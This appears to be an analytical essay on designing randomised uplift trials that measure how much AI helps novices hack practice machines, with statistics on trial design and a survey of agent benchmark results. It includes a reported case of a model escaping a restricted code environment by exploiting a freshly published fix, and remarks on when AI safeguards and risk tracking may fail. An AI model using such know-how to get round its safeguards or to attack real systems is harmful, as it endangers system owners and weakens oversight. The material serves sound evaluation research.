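AI has no effect on privilege escalation here, but it appears to lower the success rate among people with a foothold by 12 points because more weak participants reached this phase with AI. If AI had raised everyone's chance of escalating privileges by 10 points, the success rate with AI would be 40%, which still looks slightly worse than the 42% without it.

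The error can also go the other way. If AI helps people gain a foothold sooner, they have more of the hour left for privilege escalation and may do better at it for that reason alone.

Meta's analysis has this problem. Wan and colleagues started the clock for each phase when the previous one ended, so their curves for privilege escalation include only people who had already gained a foothold. This didn't distort the novices' result for privilege escalation, because none of them reached root, but it could have affected their results for exploitation and the experts' results for both phases.

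The simplest remedy is to compare the share of all participants who reach root, and the time from the start of the session until they do. These comparisons are fair because they include every participant. In the example, the share gives the correct rise, from 21% to 24%. However, neither measure shows whether AI helped with privilege escalation itself.

Statistical corrections help little here. Suppose AI never prevents anyone from gaining a foothold. Then 50 of the 80 people with AI and a foothold would have got in anyway, but nobody knows which 50. Those 50 people's success rate at privilege escalation could be anything from 0% to 48%, compared with 42% for the similar people without AI. The effect of AI on privilege escalation could therefore be anywhere from a loss of 42 percentage points to a gain of 6.

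A better way to measure it is to start every participant with a working login for an ordinary user, which keeps the randomised groups intact. Some real attackers also start from a foothold that someone else left.

If participants attempt privilege escalation on a machine they have already spent an hour trying to break into, those who had AI during the break-in may know more about the machine. Organisers can avoid this by using a different machine for privilege escalation and randomly assigning AI access again. The results will include people who could never have gained a foothold on their own, so it would help to give everyone a short unaided test beforehand and also report the uplift for those who passed.

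### Separate groups or a crossover?

A trial can split people into two groups, one working with AI and the other without it. It can also use a crossover design, in which each person attacks one machine with AI and a different one without it. The crossover design removes much of the variation caused by differences in skill, because it compares people with themselves.

If a trial with separate groups needs 115 people in each, a crossover needs roughly 115 × (1 − r) people in total, where r is the correlation between a person's results on the two machines. If r is 0.3, the crossover needs about 81 people instead of 230. Each person attacks two machines, so the number of sessions falls less, from 230 to 162.

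A fair crossover has to balance the machines and the order in which people get AI. With two machines, A and B, this takes four sequences, and the trial randomly assigns a quarter of the participants to each.

| Sequence | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine A with AI | Machine B without AI |
| 2 | Machine A without AI | Machine B with AI |
| 3 | Machine B with AI | Machine A without AI |
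| 4 | Machine B without AI | Machine A with AI |

Meta used only sequences 2 and 4. If AI raises success by 10 points and practice raises it by 6 in the second session, sequences 2 and 4 would show a difference of 16 points, because AI and practice both help in the same session. Sequences 1 and 3 would show 4 points. Averaging all four sequences would give the correct 10 points.

Even when the order is balanced, people who start with AI may learn things from it that they then use in the session without it. If those lessons raise success in that session by another 8 points, AI would appear to lower success by 4 points in sequences 1 and 3, and the average uplift across all sequences would be 6 points instead of 10. A longer break won't make people forget what they learned. Organisers can check for this carryover by analysing only the first sessions, which amount to an ordinary trial with separate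 groups, though with less statistical power.

A crossover works best for short tasks and for experienced participants, who have less to learn from one session. Separate groups are safer for novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used both designs. Ten people alternated between working with and without AI on multiple-choice and written questions, while 47 others worked in separate groups on long coding tasks, typically one task per person.

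Researchers can also use crossover results to look for the people who benefit most from AI. In Che, Poveda and colleagues' *Script Kiddie Uplift*, some novices attempted cyber tasks both with and without AI-written code. Those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. If the ranking used their unaided results, some of the gain may not be due to AI, because people who rank low after an unlucky attempt tend to do better next time anyway. Ranking participants by a separate skills test before the trial would avoid this problem.

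### Why two or three machines aren't enough

All these calculations concern uplift on the machines in the trial. Recruiting more people makes the estimate of that uplift more precise, but it doesn't show what the uplift would be on other machines.

If a trial uses only Wifinetic and Antique, its estimate of how much AI helps applies only to those two machines. Experiments that play recorded calls to animals have the same limit. According to *Bioacoustic Field Research*, if researchers test 40 animals with two recordings, each meant to represent a type of call, their conclusions apply only to those two recordings.

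To draw a wider conclusion, organisers have to treat the machines as a sample too:

variance of the average uplift = (variance of uplift between machines ÷ number of machines) + variance due to the sample of people.

Adding participants shrinks only the last term. The table assumes that uplift varies between machines with a standard deviation of 12 points. It shows the 95% margin of error that would remain, even with unlimited participants, in the average uplift across all machines of that kind.

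| Number of machines | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 2 | ±108 points |
| 3 | ±30 points |
| 10 | ±9 points |
| 20 | ±6 points |

With only two machines, the margin of error is wider than the whole range of possible success rates, because two results are hardly enough to estimate how much machines differ.

In Che and colleagues' study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Those with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), but the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers combined the separate results for the eight tasks. They estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it, where 50% means no difference. They suggest that eight tasks were too few.

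Psychologists analyse people and test materials together because, as *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* explains, the materials in an experiment are only a sample of those the researchers could have used. For a hacking trial, a model of this kind would give each person their own skill level and each machine its own difficulty and its own uplift, which would vary around a common average. Running one analysis across people and another across machines isn't an adequate substitute. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reports that this produces false findings at a different rate from the one researchers intend.

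Psychologists can also use far more test materials than a hacking trial can. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 people each responding to 40 words. At an hour per machine, 40 machines would take each participant a full working week.

With ten machines, however, each participant could attack only one or two, as long as some people attack each machine with AI and others attack it without. The main obstacle is the cost of building the machines. At the $6,000 per machine estimated earlier, ten would cost $60,000, and 20 would cost more than the entire three-machine trial. Cheap variants of one machine with new passwords don't help much, because they contain the same flaws and so count as roughly one machine.

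An organiser with only three machines can still run a useful trial, but should limit the conclusion to those machines. Such a trial may be enough to compare two AI models on the same tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating any single trial as evidence about one specific configuration, not about the effects of AI in general.

### What to tell participants

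Participants' success also depends on how much they know about the flaw. Fang and colleagues tested this with a GPT-4 agent on their 15 real flaws. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) in at least one of five attempts when it had the CVE description, and one (7%) without it.

The description may have helped the agent exploit the flaws as well as find them. Without it, the agent identified the correct flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. The experiment is from 2024, and descriptions probably make much less difference to current models. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench in 2026, mostly without descriptions, although that benchmark uses different flaws.

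ZeroDayBench, a benchmark from 2026, gives the attacker one of five levels of information. It uses real flaws ported into other programs, so an attacker who recognises the program can't look up the flaw among its published ones. It is therefore closer to a search for an unknown flaw than Fang and colleagues' test without descriptions, in which the flaws were public and the agent could search the web.

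In a trial on vulnerable hosts, each amount of information corresponds to a different kind of attacker.

| What participants receive | Similar real attacker |
|---|---|
| The target's address and a description of the flaw | Someone who reads about a new flaw and looks for systems that still have it |
| The address and the name and version of the software | Someone working from a list of systems found by an internet scan |
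| The address only, with a published flaw on the host | Someone who wants to break into a particular organisation and has to find a weakness |
| The address only, with an unpublished flaw on the host | A skilled or well-funded group looking for flaws that nobody has reported |

Giving participants more information will usually raise success rates, but it could raise or lower the uplift. In one of Zhang and colleagues' biology tasks, everyone received the published paper describing the method they needed. The researchers think this probably reduced the measured uplift, because people without AI no longer had to find the paper themselves. Giving everyone a CVE description could have the same effect, but it could instead increase the uplift if novices can't understand the description without help.

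In a trial about novices, providing the CVE description is probably most useful, because inexperienced attackers can read about published flaws and are unlikely to find new ones. Organisers who want to know how this information changes the uplift can randomly assign the description as well as AI access, which creates four groups. As when comparing novices with technical participants, comparing the uplift with and without the description takes far more people than measuring the average uplift.

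How participants are taught to use the AI also affects what a trial measures. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of AI training before assigning them to groups. Training reduces the risk that a trial will measure how well people write prompts instead of how much the AI helps them, but it also makes the participants less like untrained criminals.

Finally, organisers need to decide what people without AI may use. Ordinary search engines now include AI-written answers, so Zhang and colleagues told this group to use a search view without those answers. Hong and colleagues blocked AI models on participants' laptops and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the no-AI group still reported using them occasionally. If 20% of that group secretly used AI and got the full benefit, an 18-point uplift would appear as 14.4 points.

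## What can these machines still measure when AI agents solve them?

The strongest AI agents can now take over most easy and medium boot-to-root machines on their own. If a trial gives people one of these agents, the result depends mainly on whether they can get it running and point it at the target. The machines are still useful for testing weaker models, safeguards and different kinds of access to AI. Newly disclosed flaws are useful too, but they don't stay new for long.

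### Agents' scores on whole machines

The original PentestGPT, from 2023, relied on a human operator. Isozaki and colleagues describe a demonstration in which its developer realised that a firewall was blocking a tool, picked out the useful part of the output for the model, and wrote a script based on an exploit, all without asking the AI. So it was unclear how much of the success came from the model.

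Isozaki and colleagues set stricter rules in their own 2024 test. A person carried out PentestGPT's suggestions on 13 VulnHub machines, with a limit of five attempts on most tasks. When the AI failed a task, the person supplied the answer so the test could continue. GPT-4o completed 34% of the 152 tasks and Llama 3.1 405B completed 43%. Neither model reached root on any machine without failing at least one task.

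Newer agents do much better. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a different set of 13 machines, from Hack The Box and VulnHub. They tried several models and several kinds of software, changing only one at a time.

| Software | Language model | Machines taken over, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Original PentestGPT | GPT-4o | 5 |
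| Original PentestGPT | GPT-5 | 7 |
| Original PentestGPT | GPT-5.2 | 8 |
| A plain command line | GPT-5.2 | 8 |
| PentestGPT v2 | GPT-5.2 | 12 |

The original PentestGPT solved three more machines when it ran on newer models, and the redesigned PentestGPT v2 solved four more than that. PentestGPT v2 stores what it has learned in a database and estimates how hard each line of attack will be, so it can abandon dead ends. The median machine took it 42 minutes and cost $4.20.

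The original PentestGPT with GPT-4o took control of five machines in this test but none without help in Isozaki and colleagues' test, so scores from different sets of machines are not comparable. An agent's score also depends on the software around the model, so a trial should report both.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that all 13 machines have public solutions, which may have inflated the scores. But memorisation probably doesn't fully explain the scores. They entered PentestGPT v2 in a Hack The Box season that ran from May to August 2025, using an older model, Claude Opus 4.1. The season's 13 machines were new and had no public solutions. The agent took over all four easy machines, all four medium ones and two of the three hard ones, but neither of the two rated Insane.

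This is awkward for trials with novices, because the machines that novices have some chance of solving without AI are the easy ones, which agents also solve most reliably.

### CVE-Bench from 13% to 90%

Scores on CVE-Bench, the set of 40 real web-application flaws, have risen similarly. At its launch in March 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported that the best agents exploited 13% of the flaws in the zero-day condition and 25% in the one-day condition. In February 2026, OpenAI reported zero-day scores of 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex, both without access to the applications' source code.

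The rise from 13% to 90% is not an exact measure of progress, because the two tests differed in several ways.

| | Launch, March 2025 | OpenAI, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Tasks | 40 | 34 |
| Scoring | Solved if any of five attempts worked | Average over three attempts |
| Best zero-day score | 13% | 90% |

The scoring rule favoured the 2025 agents, which needed only one success in five attempts. But Zhu and colleagues stopped each attempt after 30 steps, and some agents might have succeeded with more.

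OpenAI left out six tasks because it had trouble moving them to its own systems. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored about 77% if it had failed all six, and about 92% if it had solved them all. OpenAI also used version 1.0 of the benchmark, which could count some failed attacks as successes. But none of these differences comes close to explaining the whole rise.

CVE-Bench now has little room to show improvement. OpenAI's security experts consider the vulnerabilities it uses relatively straightforward. With 34 tasks and three attempts at each, the difference between 87% and 90% is about three successful attempts out of 102. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than earlier models, and the security company MindFort, summarising OpenAI's results, says the same of GPT-5.6 Sol.

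Scores close to the maximum can hide large differences in ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says this happened when people compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview. The April 2026 version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, but many of the benchmarks that people first used were nearly saturated.

Irregular's short tasks have the same problem. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 each solved all 22 medium and hard tasks at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 98% on network attacks and 91% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 56% on evading detection. Irregular's later report on GPT-6 Astra gives somewhat lower averages for GPT-5.6 Sol, so small differences between these scores mean little.

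### RAND gives its trial tasks to an agent

RAND's retest matters most for uplift trials because it reused the challenges from the human trial, the harder of which almost no one had solved. Sperisen and colleagues gave these challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can run commands itself, with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 as the models.

The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the model fees totaled less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process had stopped responding. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now complete these attacks.

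The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion. RAND's researchers, not novices, ran the agent. They already knew the challenges had solutions, and they could recognise when a process was stuck. A novice might need more time or give up during installation, though Sperisen and colleagues point out that a chatbot can help with that. One model also reused another's progress, so at least one success may have been easier than a fresh attempt.

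They also suggest that unskilled people may soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already. The retest is weaker evidence for this, because every target was undefended and guaranteed to be solvable.

The retest also does not show why the agent did so much better than the people with chatbots. The models were newer, and they could run commands directly instead of advising a person. Either change could account for much of the improvement.

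### What the trial measures at the ceiling

Suppose that a share *a* of the people with AI manage to start the agent and direct it at the target, and that the agent then succeeds at a rate *g*. Everyone else in the group does as well as people without AI, who succeed at a rate p₀. If the ability to start the agent is unrelated to hacking skill, then

uplift = a × (g − p₀).

The table uses invented numbers to show what happens once the agent almost always succeeds.

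| People who get the agent working | Agent's success rate | Success without AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 10% | 51 points |
| 60% | 100% | 10% | 54 points |
| 95% | 95% | 10% | 81 points |

Making the agent perfect adds 3 points, while helping more people to start it adds 30, so a trial like this mostly measures how easy the product is to obtain, install and use. That can be worth knowing, since criminals have to install it too, but the organisers shouldn't present the result as a measure of the model's hacking ability.

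If organisers give everyone in the AI group an agent that is already running, nearly everyone in that group will succeed. The uplift is then roughly the share of people who fail without AI. Organisers could estimate it by running the agent alone a few dozen times and recruiting people only for the group without AI. They would still need a small test with people directing the agent, in case some interrupt it or send it in the wrong direction.

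If 10% of novices succeed without AI and all of them succeed with it, AI has still provided a large uplift. But a better model could not raise the success rate any further, so the trial can't be used to compare that model with this one.

Comparisons between novices and experts have a similar problem. If 10% of novices and 80% of experts succeed without AI, and everyone succeeds with it, the uplift is 90 percentage points for novices and 20 for experts. That difference only reflects how well each group did without AI.

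Scoring every phase doesn't help here, because anyone who reaches root has completed them all. Time, cost and the number of times a person had to step in can still vary, so organisers should record them.

### Active defenders or harder targets?

Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests must now include defenders who can detect and stop an attack. They accept that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. An agent might succeed against one security team and fail against another, so a trial would need several teams for its result to apply to defenders in general. Defenders may also use AI, and a test without defenders leaves out any help AI gives them.

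They object to passive targets rather than to single hosts. Organisers could have someone monitor one machine and cut off an intruder, which would be cheaper than building a defended network. This would also test whether an agent can avoid detection, but not whether it can move between hosts.

Another way to make tests harder is to use current software with no known way to break in. Irregular's FrontierCyber does this with tasks on real products that keep their normal built-in defences. Irregular plants no flaws and does not tell the model where to look. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of the 197 tasks (about 10%), so a test can leave plenty of room for improvement without a human defender.

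FrontierCyber is better suited to comparing models than to measuring uplift in novices. Irregular estimates that an experienced practitioner would need several days to find and exploit one of the flaws GPT-5.6 Sol found, which was in a widely used database system. Novices without AI would almost certainly score zero, so including them in a trial would add no information. The tasks also change as vendors fix the flaws that models find.

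Known flaws can also be hard to exploit. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to Epoch AI, it awards credit in stages, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Standard protections stay on, which makes the later stages hard.

Another demanding benchmark, ExploitGym, separates models that score almost the same elsewhere. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work. They scored 81.8% and 85.6% on CyberGym, which mainly tests whether a model can trigger known flaws, and about 26% and 39.5% on ExploitGym. A benchmark built on real, catalogued flaws can still leave room for higher scores if the flaws are hard enough to exploit.

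### Weaker models

Some models still find single hosts difficult. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a test of four open models on ten Hack The Box machines. None of the models took over any machine in ten attempts at each, though they completed between 41% and 54% of the intermediate steps on average.

The report attributes these failures to current language models' difficulty with long attacks. That conclusion is too general now that PentestGPT v2 has taken over 12 of 13 machines. But weaker open models still matter, because people can run them on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor their use. An uplift trial with such a model would be unlikely to reach the ceiling.

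Small commercial models also need testing. OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High for cybersecurity, the first time it had given that rating to the smaller, faster members of a model family. Testing on a single host takes few resources and can show whether a new small model still needs a person's help.

### Refusals and access

Easy machines can be useful for testing safeguards. If the unrestricted model nearly always succeeds, failures with the restricted version are probably due to the restrictions. Suppose 10% of people take over a machine without AI, 90% with an unrestricted agent, and 30% with the restricted version sold to the public. The safeguards have removed 60 of the 80 percentage points of uplift. On a machine that even the unrestricted agent can't solve, the same safeguards might appear to make no difference.

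Access now varies a lot between users. OpenAI published an example in which two versions of its product received the same request about a known CVE. One offered only to help check and protect the user's own systems, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built an attack and tested it on a vulnerable service. By August 2026, OpenAI was also offering approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber restrictions. The model could still refuse some requests, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. A trial that reports only the model's name omits the user's level of access, which could decide the result.

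Practice machines may make safeguards look weaker than they are. OpenAI trains its models to help with security work that has legitimate uses, but to refuse unauthorised, destructive actions on other people's systems. Attacking a practice machine is authorised, and a model that recognises it as one may help more than it would against a real company. OpenAI also tracks risk on each account over time, so a one-hour session might end before that system reacts.

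The opposite error is also possible. OpenAI sends some high-risk requests to a less capable model, so a participant could fail because a weaker model answered rather than because the model refused. Organisers should keep the full record of each session and, where they can, confirm which model produced each answer.

Organisers can also use hosts to settle the question that RAND's retest left open. They could randomly assign people to work without AI, with a chatbot, or with an agent that uses the same model as the chatbot. The difference between the last two groups would show how much people gain when the model can run commands itself. If the agent group reached the ceiling but the chatbot group didn't, the measured difference would still be useful as a minimum.

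### How long does a new CVE stay unfamiliar?

A new CVE can stay unfamiliar to a model without web access for as long as people use that model. With web access, the model may learn about the flaw as soon as somebody publishes a useful clue, which sometimes happens before the flaw has a CVE identifier.

Irregular asked GPT-5.6 Sol to escape from a restricted environment for running code. The software's developers had added a fix to their public source code 55 minutes before the test began. The model found the change, identified it as a likely fix for a security hole in the installed version, and built an exploit. It captured the flag five hours after the fix appeared, four days before the developers released the fixed version.

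This is a single case, and the model had none of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version. The case also depended on open-source software, where anyone can read a fix line by line. A flaw in a closed-source product might stay unfamiliar for longer, because an attacker would have to examine the compiled program to work out what the fix changed.

Even five hours is much shorter than the time it takes to prepare a trial, so a model with web access could have an exploit before the organisers finish building the machine. Automatic builders such as CVE-GENIE could shorten the preparation, but the trial itself may last for months. In a trial as long as RAND's, a flaw published the day before the first session would be about four months old by the last.

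Blocking the web doesn't guarantee that a flaw will be difficult either. OpenAI built one test scenario around a 2025 flaw that it originally meant the model to look up. GPT-5.3-Codex found and exploited the flaw without web access by examining how the service behaved. The later GPT-5.4 Thinking failed the same scenario in all 16 attempts, so this ability was not yet reliable.

Using a new flaw is therefore a good way to reduce how much memory contributes to uplift, but it does little to keep the task hard. To keep the flaw equally unfamiliar throughout a trial, organisers can block the live web and give both groups a copy of relevant web pages saved on a single date. They could also move the flaw into a different program, as ZeroDayBench does.

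If participants need the live web, the organisers should randomise AI access separately within each week of the trial. People with and without AI will then attempt the flaw at about the same time after its disclosure, so new publications won't favour one group because its sessions came later. The uplift may still change as more information appears, which the organisers can check by comparing early weeks with later ones.
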